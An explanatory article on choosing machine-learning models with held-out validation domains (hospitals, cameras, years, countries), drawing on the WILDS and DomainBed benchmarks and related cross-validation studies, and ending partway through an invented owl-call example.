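# Validation sets built from recorded metadata: choosing models for unseen hospitals, sites and periods, as in the WILDS benchmark

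## What problem does a held-out validation domain solve?

A held-out validation domain is a hospital, recording site or time period whose data developers keep out of training and use to choose between candidate models. They do this when the model will be used on data from a further hospital, site or period for which they have no labelled examples. The technique is part of research on distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

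In a simple example from *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The networks predicted whether there was tumour tissue in the centre of a 96-by-96-pixel square cut from a microscope slide, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The training slides came from three Dutch hospitals. On other squares from those hospitals, the networks were right 93.2% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. At a hospital outside the training set, the average fell to 70.3%.

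Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and staining appears to account for most of the variation in this kind of data. Moving one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the hospital's slides were not simply harder to read.

### Choosing a model

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's internal weights, most often by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM adjusts the weights to make the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, as small as possible over all training examples, regardless of where each example came from.

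Fitting leaves some choices to the developer. One is the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Another is when to stop training. A network can keep improving on its training examples after it has begun to get worse on other data, so developers use early stopping: they save a copy, or checkpoint, after each pass through the data and keep the best one. For the tumour detector, Koh and colleagues tried three learning rates and three penalty strengths over five passes, which makes 45 candidate models from the same slides and network design.

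Picking one of the 45 is model selection, and the validation set is there for that purpose. If $\mathcal F$ is the collection of candidates, $V$ the validation set and $\ell$ the error on one example with input $x$ and label $y$, the developer picks

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ell\big(f(x),y\big),$$

the candidate with the lowest average error on $V$. The best of 45 scores is partly luck, so the winner's score on $V$ flatters it. Hence the third part, the test set, which developers should touch only after they have chosen.

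The validation set $V$ is usually drawn at random. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes the standard procedure, which is to split the data at random into training and validation sets, then refine the architecture and the penalties by trial and error against the validation score. A random draw gives an in-distribution (ID) validation set, made up of held-out examples from the same hospitals, sites or periods as the training set. Papers also call this training-domain, pooled-source or random-split validation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set instead contains examples from places or periods that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. The tumour data include a fourth hospital for OOD validation.

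### Domains and mixtures

To build an OOD validation set, a developer needs to know which examples belong together. That information comes from a metadata field, a recorded attribute other than the input and the label: the hospital, the camera's identity number, the year. A domain is a group of examples that share a recorded value. Koh and colleagues give each domain $d$ its own data distribution $P_d$ and describe the training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

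$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of examples that come from domain $d$. In this model, each $P_d$ stays fixed and a distribution shift is a change in the weights. The tumour detector has five domains. Three have positive weight in training and weight 0 in the test, while the test hospital has weight 0 in training and weight 1 in the test.

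This kind of shift, where the test domains are entirely new, is called domain generalisation. It differs from subpopulation shift, where every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions. Suppose a model classifies land use in satellite photographs, and its training set has many images of the Americas and few of Africa. Its developers already have labelled African images, so they can weight them more heavily, or score each region separately and judge the model by its worst region, as Koh and colleagues do. Neither method needs a held-out domain. But reweighting data from three known hospitals does not provide data from a fourth. Some tasks combine both problems. The satellite dataset in WILDS has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, so the years are new but the regions are not.

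Let $R_d(f)$ be the expected error of model $f$ on domain $d$. An ID validation set, such as one made by a random split, estimates $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}R_d(f)$, but the developer wants the model with the lowest $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}R_d(f)$. When the test domains are new, the two sums share no nonzero terms, so a low value of one implies nothing about the other without an assumption about how the domains are related.

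### How familiar domains can mislead

Model selection goes wrong when the candidates rank differently at the new hospital than they did in validation. Inflated validation scores alone do not cause this. If every candidate lost 20 points at the new hospital, the best one would still be the best.

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, took eight sets of gene-expression data from breast cancer patients, trained survival models on each and evaluated them on the others. They compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which random portions of a single dataset take turns as the validation set. Ordinary cross-validation overstated accuracy for every algorithm and, more importantly for choosing a model, ranked the algorithms differently.

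On the tumour data, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain labels during training. One of them, CORAL, penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. CORAL had the highest average accuracy on the familiar hospitals, 95.4% against 93.2% for ERM, and the lowest at the test hospital, 59.5% against 70.3%. Its lead on the familiar hospitals is small compared with the spread between training runs, so the results don't clearly show that the ranking reversed. Still, a developer who saw only the scores from the familiar hospitals would have had no reason to avoid CORAL.

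D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, a misleading feature predicts the label in the training data. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. On a random split of such data, a model that uses the ink will fail once the ink is gone, but it gets a better validation score than one that ignores the ink.

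In other cases the candidates score equally well, so the score cannot be used to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores in the training domain. These models may rely on different features of the input, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only choices of this kind. In every application, they found models that scored equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe their behaviour.

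The tumour detector's accuracy also varied more at the test hospital than at the familiar ones. With hyperparameters tuned on the familiar hospitals, runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.1 points there and 4.9 points at the test hospital. But the pattern is not universal. Across eight of the ten WILDS datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution, which Koh and colleagues regard as comparable. They suggest that having several training domains and an out-of-distribution validation set may have helped.

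A held-out domain can help in both situations if the cues that fail at the test hospital also fail at the validation hospital. A model that relies on one hospital's stain, or on ink, should then score worse in validation and not be selected. If the validation hospital shares the quirk, the held-out domain doesn't help. CORAL tied for the top score at the fourth hospital, with 86.2%, and ERM came last there with 84.9%, so in that comparison the held-out scores gave no reason to reject CORAL either.

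### Three selection rules and what they assume

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two benchmarks, WILDS and DomainBed. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, such as those across hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries and years. Its standard practice is to select models on an OOD validation set. DomainBed is a software testbed for domain generalisation built on seven image-classification datasets. Most of these have only a handful of domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

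*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by DomainBed's creators Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), notes that many papers on new training methods did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so some may have used the test data. They argue that choosing a model is itself a learning problem, so it needs assumptions about how test data relate to training data, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They set out three rules. The published version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) works through them on four domains, with A, B and C available for training and D as the test domain. It splits each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).

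**Training-domain validation** is the ID rule. The developer trains every configuration on the large parts of A, B and C, pools the small parts into one validation set, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on it. This takes little compute, and it is sound if training and test examples follow similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to a theoretical result that bounds a model's error on the test domain by its error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. The bound therefore guarantees little when the hospitals are not alike.

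**Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each domain in turn. For each configuration, the developer trains three models, one on each pair of domains from A, B and C, scores each model on the domain it wasn't trained on, and averages the three scores. The developer then picks the configuration with the best average and trains it on all three domains. With 20 configurations, this takes 61 training runs instead of 20.

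This approach assumes that training and test domains come from one common population of domains (a "meta-distribution", in the paper's term) and that the aim is good average performance over that population. The unit of sampling is then the hospital, so the tumour detector's training set of 302,436 squares of tissue is a sample of only three hospitals. Average performance over three hospitals is limited evidence about the next one, which also has to be an ordinary member of the population. Koh and colleagues picked their test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the test is demanding but the hospital is not a random draw. They assigned their wildlife cameras to the training, validation and test sets at random, which fits the assumption better.

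**Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, scores each configuration on the small part of D itself. It needs no assumption about how domains are related, because it uses labels from D. A real developer would not have those labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods. They report it as a reference point and evaluate each configuration only once, at the final checkpoint, with no early stopping. Because of this limit, an oracle score can be too low as well as too high.

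The WILDS practice is closest to leave-one-domain-out validation, but it has a single fixed fold and no final retraining on the held-out data. It relies on the validation domains differing from the training domains in much the same way as the test domains do. Checking this assumption, or those behind the ID and leave-one-domain-out rules, requires labels from the test domain. Experimental results are also mixed. In DomainBed, the ID rule led to better models than leave-one-domain-out validation, while on WILDS an OOD validation set worked as well as an ID one or better.

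Holding out whole sites is older than either benchmark. Since at least 2004, biostatisticians have held out each hospital, country or study in turn for validation, a method called internal-external cross-validation. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a project that used it to compare ways of predicting heart failure in 871,687 patients from 225 general practices in England. Clinical researchers often use the method to measure how much a model's performance varies from place to place, then fit the final model on all patients, as *Developing clinical prediction models* advises. *Combining individual patient data from randomized and non-randomized studies* also recommends it for selecting models, to find out which of several candidates might do better in a new setting.

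*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends holding out each centre or region in turn rather than setting aside a single group, because rotation makes better use of the data and shows how much performance differs between them. In WILDS, by contrast, Koh and colleagues typically keep one fixed split, except for the poverty-mapping dataset, where training is fast enough to repeat over five different splits.

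## How did WILDS build its validation domains?

For each dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues picked a metadata field and divided its values among a training set, an OOD validation set and a test set. They mostly used collections that other researchers had published, and drew new splits for most of them.

| Dataset and task | Domain | Number of domains | Training | OOD validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
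| iWildCam: name the animal in a photo | camera | 323 | 243 cameras, 129,809 photos | 32 other cameras, 14,961 photos | 48 other cameras, 42,791 photos |
| Camelyon17: detect tumour tissue | hospital | 5 | 3 hospitals, 302,436 squares of tissue | a fourth hospital, 34,904 squares | a fifth hospital, 85,054 squares |
| RxRx1: tell which genetic treatment cells received | experimental batch | 51 | 33 batches, 40,612 images | 4 other batches, 9,854 images | 14 other batches, 34,432 images |
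| OGB-MolPCBA: predict the biological activity of molecules | scaffold (computed) | 120,084 | the 44,930 largest scaffolds, about 350,000 molecules | the next 31,361, about 44,000 molecules | the smallest 43,793, one molecule each |
| GlobalWheat: find wheat heads in field photos | imaging session | 47 | 18 sessions in Europe, 2,943 images | 8 sessions in Asia and Sudan, 1,424 images | 21 sessions in Australia and North America, 1,434 images |
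| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | identity mentioned, combined with the label | 16 overlapping groups | all groups, 269,038 comments | the same groups, 45,180 comments on other articles | the same groups, 133,782 comments on other articles |
| FMoW: classify land use from satellite images | year and region | 80 (16 years × 5 regions) | before 2013, 76,863 images | 2013 to 2015, 19,915 images | 2016 and after, 22,108 images |
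| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | country, and urban or rural | 46 (23 countries × 2) | 13 or 14 countries, about 10,000 images | 4 or 5 other countries, about 4,000 images | 4 or 5 other countries, about 4,000 images |
| Amazon: predict a review's star rating | reviewer | 3,920 | 1,252 reviewers, 245,502 reviews | 1,334 other reviewers, 100,050 reviews | 1,334 other reviewers, 100,050 reviews |
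| Py150: complete Python code | code repository | 8,209 | 5,477 repositories, 79,866 files | 261 other repositories, 5,160 files | 2,471 other repositories, 39,974 files |

Some of these totals differ from the overview in the original paper, which lists 2,586 Amazon reviewers and 523,846 FMoW images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives 3,920 reviewers and 141,696 images, which match the sums of the separate sets. For Py150, the overview gives 8,421 repositories, but the three sets add up to 8,209.

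Seven of the datasets also have an ID validation set, which the table leaves out. Koh and colleagues supply these sets for comparison and do not use them to choose their models.

### Many domains, divided at random

The iWildCam photos come from camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Ecologists keep installing new traps, so a model has to work on photos from cameras it wasn't trained on. Koh and colleagues built the split in three steps.

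1. They divided the cameras at random into an OOD validation group, a test group and a remainder.
2. They divided the remaining cameras' photos by date, again at random, into a training set, an ID validation set (7,314 photos) and an ID test set (8,154 photos). The ID sets therefore show familiar cameras on unfamiliar days.
3. They corrected the result. Some cameras had photos from so few dates that they did not reach all three of these sets, and an ID set is no use for a camera that is missing from training. They moved such cameras into the training set, and they also removed test photos of any species that the training set lacked.

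A camera trap usually takes several photos each time it is triggered. Koh and colleagues kept each burst in one set because its frames can be almost identical, so a network trained on one frame could classify the next correctly by memorizing the first.

When cameras are divided at random, the validation and test cameras are samples from the same population. They can still differ considerably because 32 cameras is a small sample and the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494. Koh and colleagues score this dataset by macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of that species' photos that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average across species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Their ERM models had a higher macro F1 on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0) but a lower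 accuracy (62.7% against 71.6%). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to a different mix of species and a smaller share of empty photos at the validation cameras.

WILDS also divided the Amazon reviewers and the Py150 repositories at random, with some extra conditions. The Amazon score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten reviewers have higher accuracy. Estimating this score requires many reviewers with a fair number of reviews each, so WILDS sampled only people with at least 150 reviews and put exactly 75 per person in the validation and test sets. As a result, the OOD validation set has more reviewers than the training set.

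For Py150, WILDS started from a network already trained on CodeSearchNet, another collection of code that partly overlaps with Py150. WILDS put every Py150 repository that also appears in CodeSearchNet in the training set. Otherwise, the network would already have been trained on some of the repositories that were supposed to be new to it.

RxRx1 has fewer domains. The company Recursion ran the same laboratory experiment in 51 batches, treating human cells with small pieces of RNA that each reduce the activity of a particular gene. Conditions such as temperature and reagent concentration vary slightly between batches, which changes how the cells look. Koh and colleagues took the validation and test batches from a 2019 competition on the same data.

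The four validation batches each cover a different cell type. The most common type, on which the models do best, makes up 7 of the 14 test batches but only one validation batch. The rarest type makes up one batch in each set, so it has about 3.5 times as much weight in validation as in the test. ERM scored 19.4% in validation and 29.9% in the test, a difference that Koh and colleagues attribute to the mix of cell types. Choosing a model on this validation set will favour candidates that are good at the rare cells.

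### A few domains, assigned by hand

Random assignment is much less reassuring with five hospitals than with 323 cameras. For Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital by hand because its slides looked distinctive. The slides came from an earlier competition whose training and test sets both included all five hospitals, so the original split could not measure how well a model would perform at a new hospital.

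Each hospital supplied ten slides, so the 34,904 validation squares come from only ten slides. The test set also comes from ten slides but is more than twice as large. The sizes differ because Koh and colleagues wanted equal numbers of tumour and normal squares, so slides with small tumours yielded few of either.

The ID validation set has 33,560 squares, all from the 30 training slides. Koh and colleagues cut 96-pixel-wide squares at intervals of 32 pixels, so neighbouring squares overlap, and an ID validation square can share part of its image with a training square. The ID validation set is a much easier test than a new slide from a familiar hospital would be. They decided against an ID test set because nobody in practice would have labels for a random selection of squares on a slide and none for the rest.

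GlobalWheat has 47 domains, enough for a random division, but Koh and colleagues assigned them by continent. Each domain is an imaging session with one place, one time and one sensor. Two of the Japanese sessions took place at the same site on the same day with different sensors, and two of the American ones at the same site on the same day at different stages of growth. A random division could have put one session of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model would then have been tested on a field it had been trained on.

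Koh and colleagues instead split the data by continent, with Europe in the training set, Asia and Sudan in the OOD validation set, and Australia and North America in the test set. They chose this coarser field because the aim is a model that works in new countries. Training methods that use domain labels still treat each session as a domain, and the score is still an average over sessions.

### Years in order, countries in rotation

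In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), Koh and colleagues placed the OOD validation years, 2013 to 2015, between the training and test years. A random division of years would be unrealistic because developers can only train on the past. The original collection has repeated images of the same places, so they also kept the training, validation and test locations separate. Otherwise a network could have recognised a shopping centre from an earlier picture of it.

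A split in time order has a built-in weakness because the validation period is closer to the training data than the test period is. The first validation images date from the year after the training data ends, and the first test images from four years after. ERM's average accuracy was 61.2% on the ID validation set, 59.5% on the OOD validation set and 53.0% on the test set, so most of the decline came after the validation period. On images from 2017, the last year in the data, it was 48.1%. Worst-region accuracy, which the developers used to choose the model, fell from 59.2% to 48.9% and then to 32.3% across the same three sets.

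The task in PovertyMap is to predict an index of household assets from a satellite image of a village. Surveys that measure wealth directly are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between nationally representative ones, so a model would be most useful in countries that lack a recent survey. Koh and colleagues used five different splits, or folds, of the same 23 African countries. In each fold, four or five randomly selected countries are used for OOD validation and another four or five for the test. They took the folds from the researchers who assembled the data.

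Countries differ widely, with average scores on the asset index between about −0.4 and +0.8, so a single choice of validation and test countries could easily be lucky or unlucky. Koh and colleagues train once on each of five folds and average the results. The spread between the results mainly reflects which countries were held out, whereas on the other datasets it reflects the random seed.

The rotation of countries in WILDS differs from leave-one-domain-out validation. Each fold has its own test countries and its own validation countries for early stopping, and WILDS does not average the validation scores across folds to choose one configuration for all 23 countries.

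### Scaffolds and identities

The domains in OGB-MolPCBA are scaffolds, which are groups of molecules with a similar two-dimensional structure. Chemists compute a scaffold from the molecule itself, which is also the model's input, so anyone can split any set of molecules this way without recorded metadata such as a hospital or a date. The groups can only reflect differences in structure, but drug developers expect structure to change when they look for new molecules.

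Koh and colleagues took this split unchanged from the Open Graph Benchmark, an earlier collection of datasets. It assigns scaffolds to the three sets by size, so training scaffolds have 7.8 molecules each on average, validation scaffolds 1.4, and test scaffolds exactly one. Putting large groups in training gives a method something to learn from, and using single molecules makes the test set as varied as possible. The sets have similar shares of active molecules and missing labels, so they differ mainly in molecular structure. The scaffold split makes the task harder than a random split does. ERM's average precision, which measures how well it ranks active molecules above inactive ones, was 34.4% with a random split and 27.2% with the scaffold split.

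CivilComments is the one dataset in which validation and test contain no new domains. Its domains are the identities that a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers tend to flag harmless comments as toxic because they mention one of these groups. The training data include comments about every group, but only a few about some of them. Holding out every comment that mentions Muslims, for example, would have tested for a situation that a moderator is unlikely to face.

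For the comment toxicity dataset, WILDS measured how well a model performs on each group already in its training data. It divided the comments for each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which makes 16 groups, and scored each model by its lowest accuracy on any group. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. WILDS held out articles, assigning them at random to the training, validation and test sets and keeping each article's comments together. Since the validation comments follow the same distribution as the training comments, model selection on this dataset is in-distribution selection with a worst-group score.

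### How the validation set picks the model

Koh and colleagues used the same procedure for ERM on nearly every dataset. They trained a network with each configuration of hyperparameters and scored it on the OOD validation set after every epoch, that is, every pass through the training data. They kept the best epoch for each configuration and then took the configuration whose best epoch scored highest. If $f_{h,t}$ is the network with configuration $h$ after epoch $t$, and $S$ is its score on the OOD validation set, the two steps are

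$$t^*(h)=\arg\max_t S(f_{h,t}),\qquad h^*=\arg\max_h S\big(f_{h,\,t^*(h)}\big).$$

The held-out domains thus settle both when to stop and which settings to use.

The score $S$ is the one WILDS reports for each dataset. It is macro F1 for iWildCam, worst-region accuracy for FMoW, and the 10th-percentile reviewer's accuracy for Amazon. For PovertyMap it is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban villages and one for rural villages. Py150 models are scored only on the names of classes and methods, because programmers mostly want help with those and an average over all the code would reward correct punctuation.

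*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of iWildCam and FMoW, found that selecting models separately for each metric was crucial on both datasets. For example, the model with the best average accuracy may not be the one with the best accuracy in the worst region.

ERM ignores domains during training, but model selection still gives it some benefit from the metadata, which is used to build the validation set and to compute scores such as worst-region accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe this influence as mild.

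WILDS generally tuned the learning rate and similar settings only for ERM, and reused them for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, the three methods that train with domain labels. It then tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM, which penalises features whose best linear classifier differs between domains. It left the one setting of Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss, at its default. On most datasets, the weakest penalty tried performed best on the OOD validation set, so the selected versions of CORAL and IRM were as close to ERM as the search allowed. A method that needs its own learning rate would be at a disadvantage in this comparison.

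### Why every shift in WILDS lowers performance

Koh and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. First, the split between training and test data had to cause a substantial drop in performance. Second, the split and the score had to match a real use of the model, and they consulted people who work in the field about this. They give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photos and tested only at night, which is unrealistic because any sensible developer would collect both. Third, the training data had to span several domains and include the metadata, so that a method might learn what varies between domains.

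WILDS required a drop in performance on new domains because it is meant for testing methods that make models more robust. If ordinary training already does as well on the new domains as on the old ones, there is no gap for a better method to close. A low score on the test set was not enough, because the test domains might just be harder. For example, wheat heads are difficult to tell apart where farmers plant densely, whatever data the model was trained on.

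To check whether missing domains caused the drop in accuracy on GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues moved half of the images from each test session into the training set, removed the same number of other training images, and tested on the remaining half. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. The test images and the size of the training set were the same, so the 13.7-point gap comes from the missing domains. They could not run this check on Amazon or CivilComments, which have too few examples per domain. Part of the drop on those two could be due to difficult reviewers or ambiguous comments.

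WILDS rejected BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Models trained to report which kinds of object appear in an image showed no substantial drop in performance when tested across different users, locations, times and weather. Other researchers had found drops on the same images when the task was to locate objects or trace their outlines. Whether a shift hurts performance therefore depends on the task as well as the metadata field.

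Koh and colleagues also chose which metadata field to split on by whether the resulting shift hurt performance. Amazon reviews come with a product category and a date, and the team tried splits by both. Many of these caused only modest drops, so the version in WILDS is split by reviewer. Because WILDS collects shifts that lower performance, its results can show how a held-out domain works in such cases, but not how often a new hospital, camera or year causes a drop.

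### The 2021 update, the software and the rules

In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. They did not change the labelled training, validation and test sets or the scores, so the WILDS home page describes all earlier results as directly comparable.

Some of the new examples come from the validation and test domains, including about 600,000 unlabelled squares of tissue from each of the two held-out hospitals in Camelyon17. Developers may train on these as long as they report it. A model trained on the test hospital's squares has been exposed to that hospital's staining, though not to its diagnoses, so its score measures something different from the score of a model trained only on the three original hospitals.

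Developers get the splits through a Python package. The WILDS documentation calls them `train`, `val`, `test`, `id_val` and `id_test`. `val` is the OOD validation set, except in CivilComments, where it is an ordinary validation set.

The package also has a Grouper, which turns metadata into domain labels. The developer names one or more fields, as in `CombinatorialGrouper(dataset, ['location'])`, and the Grouper gives each example a group number based on its values in those fields. With two fields, such as year and region, every combination of values becomes a group. Methods such as Group DRO need these numbers to compute a loss for each domain.

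A data loader can also use the numbers to fill each training batch, by picking a few groups and drawing the same number of examples from each. By default every group is equally likely to be picked, so a camera with 20 photos is picked about as often as one with 8,000. This grouping affects only training, and the official splits stay the same whichever fields the developer names.

For the leaderboards, Koh and colleagues ask developers to use the OOD validation sets for development and model selection, and the test sets only for the final evaluation. The main leaderboard is for training methods that use the standard network and no outside data, and other approaches go on a separate one. Camelyon17 entries need ten random seeds instead of the usual three because results vary so much between runs. Camelyon17 also has two tracks, the first of which excludes pre-trained networks and techniques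 that alter colours, because altering colours targets staining directly and would hide the effect of a more general method.

MillionTrees, a later benchmark for detecting trees in aerial images, has a leaderboard modelled on the one for WILDS. The rules on its *Submissions* page let developers choose a model with either the official OOD validation set or, where one exists, the official ID validation set. They may use the set only to select hyperparameters and may not add it to the training data afterwards. This keeps entries comparable but leaves labelled data out of training. Under the same rule, a final FMoW model could not be trained on the images from 2013 to 2015, which are the most recent labelled ones before the test period and which a developer outside a benchmark would probably want to use.

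## How do you make such a split for a new dataset?

A developer with a new dataset has to pick a metadata field, divide its values between the training, validation and test sets, and decide what to do with the held-out examples after choosing a model. The order matters because each choice limits the next.

In an invented example, a conservation group wants a model that detects the call of one species of owl in one-minute sound clips. It has labelled clips from six forests. It sets one forest aside as the test site, leaving five for development, and wants to compare 20 hyperparameter configurations.

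| Development site (invented) | Clips | Clips with an owl call | Share with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 420 | 30% |
| B | 1,200 | 300 | 25% |
| C | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| D | 800 | 50 | 6% |
| E | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| All five | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

### Choosing the field

The right field to split on is whatever will change when the model is used. If the group plans to put recorders in new forests, it should hold out forests. If it will stay in the same forests but buy a different type of recorder, it should hold out a type of recorder. If all five sites use the same recorder, the group cannot measure how a new one would affect the model by splitting these clips. It would have to collect data from another recorder or accept the risk.

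In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) chose domains for seven collections of real data recorded over time, such as brain signals, videos and readings from phones. In two of the collections, the task is to identify the stage of sleep from electrical activity in the brain. One uses recording machines as domains, because models trained on one machine often fail on another, even from a similar supplier. The other uses age groups, because a clinic's future patients may differ from the ones it has studied. ERM lost 12.3 percentage points of accuracy on new machines and 5.2 on new age groups, but the collections also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show which field matters more. If a clinic held out age groups and then replaced its machines, its validation score would not have measured how well the model works on new machines.

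The same recordings can sometimes form domains in two ways. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues give the example of a smartwatch that monitors health. Each person can be a domain because wrists differ, and so can each time of day because heart rate differs between day and night. Holding out people does not test a model on an unfamiliar time of day, since everyone in the training set has supplied readings from both day and night.

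### Keeping linked examples together

The next step is to look for linked examples, such as those from the same patient, slide or recording session, or photos from the same camera-trap burst. In the owl data, one bird may call for twenty minutes on end, and all clips from one night have the same wind and insects in the background.

Holding out whole forests keeps most linked files on the same side of the split. The group should still check for links between forests, such as a file that someone stored under two site names. If it also wants an ID validation set from the training forests, it should hold out whole nights.

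Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, measured the effect of such links on satellite positions from 43 female elk in Alberta. Their model used features of the environment to predict which places elk would choose. They ran cross-validation with five folds in three ways:

- With each elk's positions scattered over all five folds, the model appeared outstanding.
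- With all of an elk's positions in one fold, the scores were clearly lower on average and varied much more between folds.
- With elk whose home ranges overlapped also in the same fold, the scores fell no further.

The individual animal was therefore a large enough unit for these data. A developer who is unsure which unit to split by can likewise make the groups coarser until the score stops falling.

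Some data have no ready-made groups. Plant or bird counts, for example, may cover a whole landscape, where nearby points resemble each other more than distant ones (spatial autocorrelation). Ecologists then divide the map into blocks and hold out whole blocks. Roberts and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, where they could find a model's true error by applying it to the other 99 landscapes. Random splits underestimated the error, and block splits gave much more accurate estimates. The blocks had to be substantially wider than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated, about 10 cells. An alternative is to hold out one cell at a time and drop all training cells within a certain radius of it. For that method, a radius equal to the correlation distance was enough.

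Links can also change which model gets chosen. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues generated body masses for 50 related species and used several methods to choose among eight regression equations of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation chose the right complexity in no more than 18% of the 100 runs, and more often chose an equation that was too complex. Holding out blocks of related species worked well, but the best method was a regression that models the relatedness directly, which chose correctly in 60% of runs.

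Blocks can also make a test too hard. If the northern block contains all the cold places, a model trained on the rest has to extrapolate to colder temperatures. Roberts and colleagues warn that this overstates the error for users who only want to fill gaps within the conditions they have already surveyed. Random cross-validation may be fair for those users. They also note that few studies had compared blocked estimates with the error on truly independent data. They advise making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading the range of conditions evenly over the folds. If the blocks are too large, model selection may favor a model that is good at extrapolation its users don't need.

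### Checking the classes

Domains rarely contain the same mix of classes. In the owl data, 30% of the clips from forest A contain a call, but only 5% of those from forest E do. A model that never reports an owl would be right on 95% of E's clips. The group should therefore use a score that gives the two classes equal weight, such as the average of the model's accuracy on clips with a call and its accuracy on clips without one. E has only 30 clips with a call, though, so each missed call lowers the accuracy on those clips by more than three percentage points.

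A class that is missing from a domain causes a harder problem. If E had no owls, the group could use its clips to measure false alarms but not missed calls. In a task with many species, one species might live in a single forest. If the group held out that forest, no configuration could learn the species, and the validation score would partly measure errors that model selection cannot fix. The group could keep that forest in training, leave the species out of the score, or combine small forests into one validation group.

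With many domains, a computer can look for a balanced assignment. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, did this for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive with microscope slides from many hospitals. They call the method preserved-site cross-validation. It puts each hospital in a single fold and makes the share of patients with each outcome as equal as possible across folds. One way to write the problem is

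$$\min_{z}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} z_{sk}\,n_{sc}-\frac{N_c}{K}\Big)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{k} z_{sk}=1,\;\; z_{sk}\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $n_{sc}$ is the number of patients from hospital $s$ in class $c$, $N_c$ is the total in that class, and $K$ is the number of folds. The variable $z_{sk}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ goes into fold $k$ and 0 otherwise. Because the sum contains squares, this is a quadratic programme, and standard software exists for such problems.

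Howard and colleagues applied the method to 58 prediction tasks across six types of cancer, with three folds each. In 32 tasks the balance was as good as in ordinary cross-validation, which ignores hospitals. Seven tasks, all in colorectal cancer, were seriously imbalanced. Fewer hospitals had contributed data on that cancer. In one of these tasks, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients. One organisation had supplied most of the patients whose result was known, so any split that keeps hospitals whole would be imbalanced.

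Howard and colleagues found that some scores fell sharply when no hospital appeared in both training and validation. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer reliably predict 20 of the 56 features they could predict under ordinary cross-validation. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Scores for features that pathologists can see on the slide, such as tumour grade, mostly changed little.

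Shortcuts based on the hospital are a likely reason. Networks could identify the hospital that sent a slide with an AUROC of at least 0.964, and standardising the colours did not prevent this. Each feature was also more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped to predict the feature. Howard and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes: some mutations were so rare that chance could have changed the scores, and a real biological association found at only one hospital would also disappear under this split. They used the folds to estimate performance, but the same folds can be used to choose hyperparameters.

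### One fixed holdout or a rotation

The owl group now has to decide how many forests to hold out. Using more forests for validation makes the score less dependent on the peculiarities of one place, but leaves fewer for training. With five forests, holding out two would leave only three for training, so the realistic options are to hold out one forest or each in turn.

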